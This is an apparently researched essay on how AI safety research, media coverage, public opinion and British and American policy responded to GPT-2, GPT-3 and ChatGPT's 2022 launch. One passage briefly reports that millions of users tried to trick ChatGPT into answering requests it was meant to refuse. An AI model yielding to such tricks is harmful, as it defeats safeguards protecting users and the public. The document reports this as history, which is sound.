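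In May 2019 OpenAI turned its decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model into a procedure called staged release. It published a version with 345 million parameters and gave two larger ones, including the full model, only to partners in AI and security research. Before each step it considered how easily people could get coherent text from the model, how soon others would copy it, and whether there were signs of misuse. It also published about 250,000 sample texts for each combination of model and settings so that researchers could study bias and detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), published that August, describes the pauses as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI released the full model some months later.

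Many researchers disliked OpenAI's policy on releasing GPT-2. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that critics, many of them academics, thought the danger was overblown, and that some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI had shown a demonstration version to selected news outlets but refused to give other researchers the model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the online magazine The Gradient, urged the company to release it. Another writer set out the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) because few people had done so thoughtfully, but did not claim to know whether release was the right choice.

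OpenAI also had defenders. In The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* responded to the comparison with Photoshop, which had also made fakes possible, by arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The charge of hype should also be weighed against how good the model looked at the time. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern who had worked on dialogue systems in late 2016, and had searched their output for a single plausible sentence, described being shocked by GPT-2's story about unicorns who spoke English.

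The quarrel over GPT-2 reached the newspapers, which reported that AI research was becoming too dangerous to release. GPT-2 had both press coverage and strong technical results, but it produced no visible change in government policy or public campaigning. Press coverage alone was apparently not enough to change either. Readers could not try the full model themselves, and most of the stories were about a company's decision to withhold it.

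### The dispute over GPT-2 in 2025

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in 2025, OpenAI gave another account of its earlier caution, saying it had been careful because it expected AGI to arrive in one sudden step. In such a "discontinuous world", developers can only practise for that moment by treating existing systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI cited its handling of GPT-2 as an example. It now expected gradual progress and preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, learning from their use and improving the next ones.

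Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected. Nolan reports that he said a belief in sudden AGI had played no part in the decision. OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which in his view was already iterative deployment. He worried that if OpenAI treated its caution in 2019 as a mistake, anyone who wanted to delay a future model might have to show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

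The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI said it feared deceptive, biased and abusive text from the model it had just trained, and did not mention a sudden arrival of AGI. The later account has some support too. In February 2019 OpenAI quoted a prediction in its charter that safety concerns would make it publish less over time, and described GPT-2 as perhaps an early case. That sounds partly like practice for later models, though a company can practise for more dangerous models without expecting them to appear suddenly. Brundage's account is also slightly oversimplified, since OpenAI did not describe a staged release until May, three months after it first withheld the model. He co-wrote both announcements, so he knew the reasons at first hand but also had a reputation to defend.

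Neither side disputes that a technical result changed OpenAI's publication policy years before ChatGPT. They disagree about whether the threat justified the change.

### GPT-3 and safety work on language models

Safety researchers then changed what they studied. In early 2020 much of their work still concerned game-playing agents, image classifiers or pure theory, but by 2022 large language models were a main subject. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, is one example. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues began publishing studies of the small circuits inside an image classifier. By the end of 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, where a team was applying the same approach to transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3. The number of papers on this kind of interpretability rose from about 34 in 2020 to about 69 in 2021.

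OpenAI changed its safety work in response to use of GPT-3 by developers, not the general public. After giving developers access to its models for two years, the company reported in *Language model safety and misuse* that it had learned far more about safety and misuse than it could have from research alone. The misuse it saw often differed from what it had feared most. It also found existing tests of language models inadequate, so it began building new benchmarks and classifiers.

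Three of the field's best-known organisations started in 2021. Anthropic's founders included Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who had all worked on the GPT-2 announcement, and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. In an early project, Redwood Research tried to build a language-model system that would never continue a story with someone getting hurt. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

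All three organisations were founded before ChatGPT, so it cannot have caused them, but the timing does not establish that GPT-3 did. The case is strongest for Anthropic, because some of its founders had built GPT-3 and knew its abilities before anyone else. Even so, they had seen the scaling trend before GPT-3 existed, and disagreements inside OpenAI may have decided when they left. ARC began with theoretical work that did not depend on any particular model. More money for safety research was also available by 2021, which made it easier to start an organisation, whatever the founders' reasons.

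### Counting the staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The technical staff had grown by about 21 percent a year since 2010, with a visible rise around 2020. Growth in non-technical staff picked up around 2023, although a straight line also fits those figures well.

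McAleese found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, noted when each started, and used public information to guess how many safety staff each had. The table below groups the organisations in his two lists by founding date. A few, such as OpenAI, are on both lists.

| Founded | Technical | Non-technical | Advocacy groups among the non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2016 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
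| 2016–2019 | 8 | 11 | 0 |
| 2020–2022 | 26 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023–2025 | 30 | 20 | 6 |

Twice as many technical groups started in 2020–2022 as in all earlier years. Ignoring closures, the number of technical groups grew fastest just before ChatGPT, by about 44 percent a year in 2020–2022, compared with 27 percent in the previous four years and 21 percent in the following three. By contrast, eighteen non-technical groups started in 2023 and 2024, almost as many as in the previous seven years combined.

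The staff curves are less reliable than the founding dates because McAleese applied each organisation's present size to every year since it began. He therefore counted 30 safety staff at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year DeepMind started, and 40 at Anthropic from its first year. One reader who was in the field in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this work, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. His 2022 estimate had assumed that each group started with one person and grew steadily.

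This simplification overstates the size of the early field, so true growth was probably faster than 21 percent. It also makes each organisation's founding appear as a sudden jump. The groups that started in 2021 add 110 people to that year, though many of those people joined later, some of them surely after ChatGPT. The rise in the curves around 2020 is therefore partly a result of the method. If an old organisation tripled its safety team in 2023, the curves would not show it.

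Founding dates can also hide a change in what an organization works on. OpenAI's 15 technical safety staff are in the language-model category from 2016, three years before GPT-2. MIRI moved half its team to machine learning, but the change doesn't appear because all its technical work has a single label. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, has a founding date of 2023 but began in 2022 as a project within ARC, so a reader relying on the founding date would count it as a response to ChatGPT.

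The boundaries of the field are also uncertain. McAleese counted 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member of the center thought 18 was more accurate. The non-technical list includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, though someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of them dealt with the risks of very advanced AI.

The organisations' founding dates suggest that staffing growth accelerated in 2023, although if growth followed a straight line, the same number of staff were added every year. But 85 of the 184 non-technical staff at organisations dated 2023 or 2024 work for the British and American institutes or the European AI Office. Those jobs show that governments were responding to AI, but they are weak evidence of whether researchers and nonprofits already in the field had changed their approach.

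### Policy work that came early

The evidence so far suggests that research followed technical results, while outward-facing work came later. Policy institutes are an exception. AI Now started in 2017, the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2018, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington in 2019. More non-technical than technical groups appeared between 2016 and 2019.

Some people in the field were also talking to powerful outsiders. In mid-2017 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI, 2017) reported that Bostrom was advising key figures in AI policy and had presented to the heads of leading Chinese technology firms. Brundage, then on its staff, had written a guide to careers in AI policy and joined a workshop on AI and nuclear security. Companies were organising too. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that representatives of Apple and OpenAI had joined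 the Partnership on AI, an industry body, at about the time that MIT and Harvard announced a fund for the ethics and governance of AI.

Policy work, like technical work, was under way before ChatGPT, but attempts to win over the public and demand restrictions on AI came later. All 11 non-technical organisations that started between 2016 and 2019 did research or governance work, mostly for specialists and officials. McAleese's lists contain no new advocacy group between 2015 and 2021.

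Officials had little reason to act on the advice they received, since other experts disagreed with it. In early 2017, less than a year after AlphaGo's match in Seoul, the JASON group of scientific advisers told the US Department of Defense that there were "no present signs" of a revolution in AGI. The group called claims of existential threats "at best uninformed".

Some of the delay in public advocacy was deliberate. In May 2016, Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that raising the profile of AI risk could do harm. He thought journalists had already exaggerated the danger, and that more publicity might lead to premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the whole subject. He also worried that if Open Philanthropy paid people to discuss misuse, they would have an incentive to attract as much attention as possible. He preferred to support careful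 analysis of when regulation would make sense, even if it would not make sense for the foreseeable future. He objected to publicity partly because he thought the AI systems of 2016 posed few risks and did much good. More capable systems could therefore have weakened his case against publicity even if the public had never taken an interest.

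## How ChatGPT made an existing capability widely known

The models that led researchers to change course before 2022 had few users outside AI research. ChatGPT reached millions of people within weeks, although it was only a modest improvement on models that OpenAI was already selling to developers. Its release comes close to a natural experiment because public use changed enormously while capability changed little. New technical evidence is therefore a poor explanation for changes in the following weeks, at least among people who already knew the earlier models.

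### What developers already had

On 27 January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its API, which developers use to connect OpenAI's models to their own software. GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet rather than to do what a user asks. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, gave an example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might write about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how a random web page would continue. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

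OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT's extra training used less than 2 percent of the computing power and data of the original training, and it left scores on academic language tests roughly unchanged. OpenAI said this process "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out with prompts.

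The models kept improving during 2022. Developers were using text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5, months before ChatGPT, though OpenAI did not at first tell them that it was no longer GPT-3. At the end of November OpenAI announced text-davinci-003, which followed more complex instructions and wrote better long texts. ChatGPT came out just afterwards. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT launched six months ago* (2023) recalls that the AI community was busy at the time with the NeurIPS conference in New Orleans, where people had been whispering about GPT-4. The two releases are the nearest thing to a controlled comparison in this history, since both models belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, but only ChatGPT, which was for anybody rather than just developers, became famous.

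*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by the Washington policy centre CSET on how governments and companies reveal their intentions about AI, noted that OpenAI's customers were already using GPT-3.5 widely when ChatGPT launched. It presumed that this was why OpenAI published no safety testing for ChatGPT as detailed as it later did for GPT-4. OpenAI staff gave a similar reason in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023). Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said the team had not thought of ChatGPT as a completely new risk because GPT-3.5 was already out in the world. John Schulman, a co-founder, said its raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of earlier models. Leike said the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year. This slightly overstates the continuity, because OpenAI had built the January 2022 InstructGPT from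 GPT-3, not GPT-3.5.

OpenAI made ChatGPT free to use and gave it a chat interface. It also added conversations to the training data so that the model could answer follow-up questions and admit mistakes. Registered users could already use the company's earlier models without writing code, by typing prompts into a web page called the Playground. But GPT-3 had often needed carefully worded prompts, whereas ChatGPT users who got a poor answer could say what was wrong with it. OpenAI had also never pitched the earlier versions to the general public.

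### Low expectations inside OpenAI

OpenAI nearly did not release ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on tools for particular fields. It reversed that decision in November, after those tools failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion attracted wide interest. "None of us were that enamored by it," said Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch, according to the account Willison quoted in 2023. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, later said that the directors learned of it on Twitter (South China Morning Post, *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*).

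In March 2023, Leike still could not say what was driving ChatGPT's popularity. Schulman had expected people to find it intuitive but had not expected it to reach the mainstream. Agarwal thought the staff worked with the models so much that they forgot how surprising the models could be to outsiders.

These people knew better than anyone what the model could do, and they did not expect much public interest. So the size of the response depended on something other than the technical advance they had measured. Their accounts also contradict *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), which describes the launch as a "carefully staged" media event. OpenAI intended people to try the chatbot and send feedback, but it did not plan for a mass audience.

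The Forbes report reveals a weakness in the natural experiment. Excitement about image generators helped bring about ChatGPT's release, so interest in AI was already rising and would probably have kept rising for a while without ChatGPT.

### From use to coverage

ChatGPT had more than 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch, according to *The politics of AI*. A year before the launch, OpenAI's platform had tens of thousands of developers, so the number of people using its language models directly had grown at least a thousandfold, though many others had probably already read GPT-3's text in products those developers built.

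Users then showed one another what they had found. Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots in the first days. Rauchfleisch and colleagues collected 3.8 million tweets that mentioned ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between the launch and 1 February 2023. They used a language model to classify the stance of each tweet, and a manual check found 87 percent of its labels correct. About 51 percent of the tweets were neutral, 31 percent positive and 18 percent negative. A fifth of the users had tweeted about ChatGPT within the first 12 days. Activity dipped in mid-December and picked up in January, after news of a paid version and of Microsoft's interest in investing.

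Programmers and others with technical jobs tended to join early, while writers and editors came later and were less favourable. On 10 December a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors responded angrily. They objected on grounds of ethics and artistic integrity and feared that creative work would lose its value, whereas the AI safety field had been warning about other dangers.

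The discussion became more critical over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues attribute this to sceptical newcomers rather than to early users changing their minds. They found that users who joined later were less positive on average, but they gave each user a single average score, which cannot show whether anyone's opinion changed.

Searches for AI and news coverage of it rose at about the same time. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports that Google Trends data show a surge in interest in AI immediately after the launch, to a level several orders of magnitude above the previous year's. Google Trends is a poor basis for so large a figure, because it scales searches from 0 to 100 relative to the highest point on the chart, but the increase is clear.

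For their main study, Ryazanov and colleagues used Google to find articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch. Removing duplicates and irrelevant results left 5,846 articles that mentioned AI. The monthly average rose 6.4-fold, from 132 to 842. They call the increase tenfold in their abstract, which the monthly averages do not support. Some of the growth could also come from the search method, because Google may rank recent articles higher.

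At most of the sites, between half and three quarters of the later articles mentioned ChatGPT. Even without three quarters of them, about 210 articles a month would remain, more than the total before the launch. Journalists were therefore writing more about AI in general, not only about ChatGPT. Some sites had hardly covered AI before. For example, only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the collection came from the first six months.

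The coverage also focused more on danger. Ryazanov and colleagues used software to find semantic frames, which are standard descriptions of a situation and the roles in it. The verb "warn", for example, belongs to a frame with a speaker and a topic. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Because coverage also grew, the number of such articles rose from about 50 a month to about 380. The later articles mentioned AI more often, so each had more chances to contain a danger-related frame. But these frames also rose from 1.76 to 2.19 percent of all frames, which the additional mentions do not explain.

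Two people then read 400 of the danger-related sentences, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 percent. Most of the increase concerned specific misuses such as fraud and cheating in exams, but vague or very broad threats from AI also roughly doubled, to about 30 percent of the sentences. Executives, politicians and experts appeared more often too. The study cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from that of later events, because its post-launch period runs to the end of May 2023 and includes the release of GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause.

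### Who wrote about risk in Sweden

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), a study of Swedish newspapers, helps show what happened before GPT-4. A search of the opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 found 318 articles that mentioned AI, but only 74 were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the 74 and judged whether each argued mainly about a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete problems such as biased facial recognition, while long-term risks were hypothetical scenarios and threats to humanity's existence.

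The number of articles rose markedly from January 2023, two months before GPT-4 was released. Most of the increase was in articles about short-term risk, but those about long-term risk also increased. On 18 February a writer in *Göteborgs-Posten* accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, arguing that systems like ChatGPT were a small step from AGI. At least one public warning of catastrophe was therefore a response to ChatGPT and the older technology behind it.

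Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles. Politicians wrote 14, or 12 by another count in the same paper. None of the politicians' articles concerned long-term risk, and most did not argue about risk at all. Academics wrote 8 of the 11 articles on long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of those 8, and none were by a computer scientist. A few willing writers could thus account for much of a small country's debate about catastrophe. The sample is too small to show much about month-by-month timing, and opinion pages are a poor guide to what politicians were discussing in private, but there is little sign that Swedish politicians took up the subject as quickly as the press did.

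### Public concern rose later than public use

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center (2026) has asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The percentages are below.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
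| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

The second survey began on 12 December 2022, twelve days after ChatGPT's launch, when the chatbot already had well over a million users. Concern had barely changed. It rose by 14 points sometime in the next seven and a half months, a period that also included the release of GPT-4, the open letter and many warnings from experts. The editors of Asterisk noticed the same delay. When they began commissioning an issue on AI in January 2023, they expected their hardest task to be persuading anyone beyond "a small community of professional worriers". By the time they published it, the public conversation about risk had changed greatly.

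First-hand experience can explain only part of the rise in concern. In a survey that Digital Trends cited some months after the launch, 14 percent of respondents had tried ChatGPT. If the figure was similar among the people Pew asked, use alone could explain the 14-point rise only if almost everyone who tried the chatbot became more concerned than excited because of it. That is implausible, because few of the early tweets were negative. Much of the change must have come from what people read, saw on television or heard from others.

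Answers to Pew's question about concern have hardly changed since 2023, although AI systems have become far more capable and the share of Americans who use ChatGPT has more than doubled. That increase is approximate because the wording of the question about use changed. Pew's question about concern records only whether concern or excitement is stronger, so a person who was slightly worried in 2023 and is alarmed in 2026 would give the same answer both times. People may therefore have kept responding to progress, but the answers give no sign that each new advance made more of the public concerned.

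### Attention to the earlier systems

AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all came out before Pew first asked this question, and the Twitter study covers only ChatGPT, but news coverage allows a rough comparison with earlier systems. Ryazanov and colleagues report that several earlier studies found a steep rise in AI coverage beginning between 2014 and 2016. AlphaGo's match in Seoul came at the end of that period, so it may have added to the rise but cannot have started it. Counts of English-language articles also miss most of AlphaGo's audience, which was in East Asia.

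The review reports Nguyen and Hekman's finding that coverage in leading British and American outlets declined after 2018, so GPT-2 and GPT-3 came out while coverage was falling. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, another study by Nguyen found that mentions of risk also became less common in 2020 and 2021, the years just after GPT-3. Annual totals could hide a short burst of stories about GPT-2, and those outlets differ from the free sites in the later study. But neither system led to a lasting increase comparable to the one that followed ChatGPT.

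Public access alone had not been enough to produce such an increase for image generators. DALL-E 2 and Midjourney opened to testers in the summer of 2022, and coverage grew, but they caused much less discussion than ChatGPT did. Rauchfleisch and colleagues suggest that this was because text matters in more jobs than pictures do, people find machine-written text harder to recognise, and Microsoft's backing gave ChatGPT extra weight. Public chatbots were not new either. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that he had thought the odds were against it because so many chatbots had been tried before.

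ChatGPT put a capable model on a public website. Earlier, a capable model on the API had not become famous, and less capable chatbots on public websites had not kept people's interest. The response to ChatGPT might have been small if either capability or public access had been missing, so nobody can neatly divide the credit between them.

### Using ChatGPT as a test of it

People who read about GPT-2 in 2019 had to judge it from examples others had chosen, without knowing whether these were typical or the best of many. ChatGPT users could ask about their own work, check the answers and try again. For people who did not read technical papers, this was a direct test of an AI system, and probably their first. It therefore counts as technical evidence as well as attention, even though developers had had access to the same information for months. Even a specialist such as Barnett had learned from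 it.

Casual use is an unreliable test, however. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, and that it could claim not to know something but answer correctly when the question was slightly rephrased. A user could therefore easily overrate or underrate the model. Screenshots were worse evidence than a user's own attempts, since people shared the most impressive or absurd ones. Many people never tested a chatbot themselves. In February 2026, 51 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they did not use chatbots at all, and 24 percent used one every day.

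Wide use also affected OpenAI's own priorities. Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had "made a lot of issues that we knew existed really bubble up" and become critical. The company already knew, for instance, that users could trick the model into answering requests it should refuse, but it was now working harder on the problem because millions of people were trying to do so. Attention had changed what staff worked on, though what they knew had changed little. This was partly reasonable, since a known flaw does more harm when more people can exploit it. Staff also learned some new things, such as how much people would probe ChatGPT's political views, which Schulman had underestimated.

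CSET reports that the enthusiasm for ChatGPT made other companies feel they had to hurry, and that Google set up a fast track through its internal safety and ethics reviews. CSET considered this close to the race OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

### How far the comparison holds

The assumption that capability stayed constant is only approximately true. Fedus said that the conversational data had "a big positive impact", and ChatGPT handled the rock-throwing puzzle more reliably than text-davinci-002. Standard benchmarks did not measure how well a model works out what a person means over several exchanges, which was what made ChatGPT useful for most purposes. The staff were right that little had changed on the benchmarks, but they understated how much the product had improved.

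The comparison also holds for only a short time. Early in 2023 Microsoft introduced Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran on a newer OpenAI model, and GPT-4 followed in March. The first hundred million users, the early tweets and the start of the Swedish debate all came before these stronger models, but most of the rise in American concern may have come after them.

GPT-4 was a large technical advance, and it gave the new audience a second model to compare with ChatGPT. People who had never looked at a benchmark could now judge for themselves how fast AI was improving. The pace looked faster than it was, because perhaps twice as much time had passed between OpenAI's training of the two underlying models as between their releases.

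## How public attention moved governments in 2023

By the end of 2023, thirteen months after ChatGPT's release, Britain had hosted an international summit on AI safety, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and the European Union had agreed on a law with special duties for the makers of large models. The EU had been working on its law since 2021, but neither Britain nor the United States had done anything on this scale about AI safety after GPT-2 or GPT-3. Public attention is an obvious explanation. Other possible causes are company lobbying, the proposals specialists had spent years preparing, and GPT-4's greater capability.

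### Theories of agenda setting

Agenda setting is the process by which some issues and not others get serious attention from government. The American political scientist John Kingdon studied it by interviewing people who worked on health care and transport policy. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, summarises Kingdon's account as three partly independent streams of activity. In the problem stream, people use statistics, events and experience with existing programmes to argue that government should deal with something. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, and those that look feasible and fit officials' values tend to survive. The political stream consists of the public mood, the activity of interest groups and who holds office. A policy window opens when a problem, a proposal and favourable politics come together. It soon closes, so people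 promoting a proposal must act quickly.

Specialists had proposed AI policies before 2022. In 2019, for example, OpenAI asked governments to measure progress in AI capabilities. If Kingdon was right, ChatGPT could have changed the problem and political streams within weeks, and officials would then have taken up whatever proposals the specialists had ready.

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for something sudden that draws attention to a problem. It could be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) proposes limiting the term to crises and disasters. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to officials and the public at the same time. The Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska is one of his main examples. ChatGPT's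 launch does not fit this definition because, although it was sudden and public, it had no location and no obvious victims.

ChatGPT fits Kingdon's looser definition of a focusing event better, which includes symbols and personal experiences. One of his examples was the CAT scanner, an expensive machine that became a symbol of the rising cost of medicine. Kingdon thought that such symbols catch on because people already vaguely sense a problem, and that they reinforce a trend more than they start one. Politicians could also try ChatGPT themselves, which made it a personal experience too. A teacher worried about cheating, an illustrator worried about copyright and a safety researcher worried about extinction could each cite it to officials as proof. An oil spill leaves less room for interpretation, since people can at least agree that the oil should not be there. Still, Birkland argues that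 large disasters also become symbols to which people attach their own meanings, and that an event can break a deadlock or speed up a trend but does not guarantee a change in policy.

Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) points out that Kingdon's account has trouble explaining why policy often stays the same for years. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain both these stable periods and sudden changes. Small communities of specialists handle most issues out of public view. Baumgartner and Jones call such a community a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it and a favourable image protects it. Civilian nuclear power in America was a policy monopoly while people associated it with progress and expertise. The monopoly began to collapse when opponents associated nuclear power with danger.

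In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) trace sudden policy change to limits on attention. Specialist communities can work on thousands of issues at once, but a president or a legislature can handle only a few. Once an issue reaches that level, newcomers join in and small changes can set off larger ones. In the late 1960s, for instance, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues could not tell which of the three was the main cause, because each reinforced the others. The same difficulty arises with AI in 2023.

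They also compare policy to a pile of sand, where adding grains one at a time can eventually cause a landslide. Steady technical progress could have built up pressure on governments in the same way.

In Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, the public discovers a problem that has existed for some time and becomes alarmed and eager to solve it. People then realise what they would have to give up to solve it, their interest gradually declines, and the problem gets less attention for a long period. Downs relied on his own impressions, but *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak of activity, which came when public concern was highest or just afterwards. In five areas with peaks in the 1940s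 or 1960s, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. The study's first "decade" lasted less than seven years and its last more than twelve, which may inflate that figure. Still, if AI follows the same pattern, a short burst of attention can have a long effect when a government uses it to set up an organisation.

Baumgartner and colleagues argue that public priorities influence decisions more where there is little "institutional friction", meaning few procedures and approvals to get through. If so, public attention to AI should have produced summits and executive orders sooner than laws.

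### What American officials wrote before ChatGPT

Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, studied the American AI policy agenda in the years just before ChatGPT. He coded 63 strategic documents, about 2,300 pages, that the federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and later collected on its website. He recorded the problems, solutions, events and statistics that officials discussed in each paragraph.

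Schiff separated focusing events into two groups. "Traditional" events concerned industry, geopolitics, technical advances, expert warnings or games, and would include AlphaGo. The other group consisted of protests, scandals and disasters, such as wrongful arrests after errors in facial recognition. Forty documents mentioned at least one traditional event, but only ten mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster. Traditional events made up nearly 96 percent of all event mentions, though warnings from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Schiff counted only 274 mentions of events of any kind, compared with 4,689 of policy problems and 5,155 of solutions.

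Officials had noticed technical progress, but they mostly treated it as a reason to invest. The problem they raised most often was that the country might miss out on AI's benefits. Innovation was the dominant theme of 40 documents, ethics of 12 and geopolitics of four. Only 13 documents considered public opinion. This looks much like a policy monopoly, in which experts are in charge and the technology has a favourable image. Schiff coded the documents alone. Nearly all of them came from the executive branch, so they are weak evidence of what legislators thought.

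*Bridging the Gap* (2021) attributes more influence to scandals than Schiff does. Its examples of policy shifts after high-profile incidents include resistance to a British algorithm for screening visa applications, a law on the use of AI in job interviews, and a California law that requires bots to identify themselves. Both accounts can be right, because these were narrow measures against particular uses of AI, while Schiff was studying national strategy, in which the same incidents played little part.

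Members of Congress tweeted slightly more about AI when public interest rose between 2017 and 2019. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) covers 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from those years. When public tweets in a week were one standard deviation higher, tweets from Congress were 22.4 percent above their average of fewer than seven a week, an increase of about one and a half tweets. The effect in the other direction was only 2.4 percent. Outside events could have influenced both groups at once, and Schiff warns against treating the result as proof of causation.

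Schiff found that public tweets about innovation were associated with 20.2 percent more tweets on that theme from Congress, but found no statistically significant effect for ethics or for competition with China. Yet over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress members' AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8. Members must have picked up the subject mostly from elsewhere, perhaps from the press, academics or campaign groups.

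### Stories and expert information

In late 2021 Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment to test what interests legislators in AI. Working with an AI think tank, they sent each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, only some background on the think tank. Half of the six emphasised technological competition and half ethics. The competition story was about rivalry with China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police had arrested because of a facial recognition error. The Schiffs then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI that December.

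*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, by Schiff and Schiff, reports that expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 percent over the control and stories raised it by 34 percent, and treats the two as equally effective. The percentages are relative, so a rise from 3 legislators in 100 to 4 would look as large as one from 30 to 40. Ethical and economic messages worked equally well. Legislators responded more in states with well-resourced legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy. *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) advises advocates on either side not to underestimate stories.

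In the experiment, a year before ChatGPT, a fact sheet could interest politicians about as much as a story. This is evidence against a crude version of the attention theory, in which politicians ignore technical information until something dramatic happens, although clicking on a link is a much smaller step than casting a vote. Senninger and Seeberg, in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To*, likewise note that earlier research identified statistics as one of four kinds of information that may matter to politicians, along with public concern, news stories and the attention of rival parties.

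The emails could not make AI urgent for legislators. A legislator could read one, attend the webinar and go back to working on the budget. By early 2023, the same legislator was also hearing about AI from newspapers, constituents and colleagues, and could use ChatGPT at home.

### Britain

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers proposed five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, which existing regulators would apply in their own fields. They planned no new regulator and, at first, no new law. Most of this came from a July 2022 policy paper, so officials had chosen their approach before ChatGPT was released.

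The government had already started to respond to language models in another way. On 13 March, in a review of defence and foreign policy, it promised a taskforce on foundation models, which are large models that companies can adapt to many uses. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day, so GPT-4's results are unlikely to have prompted the promise. On 24 April ministers gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and compared it to the one that had obtained Covid vaccines. Safety was one of its aims, along with building up British capability and spreading the use of safe AI through the economy.

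On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they discussed the risks of AI, including existential threats. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Later that month the government appointed Ian Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* in April about a race to build "God-like AI". He began recruiting safety researchers.

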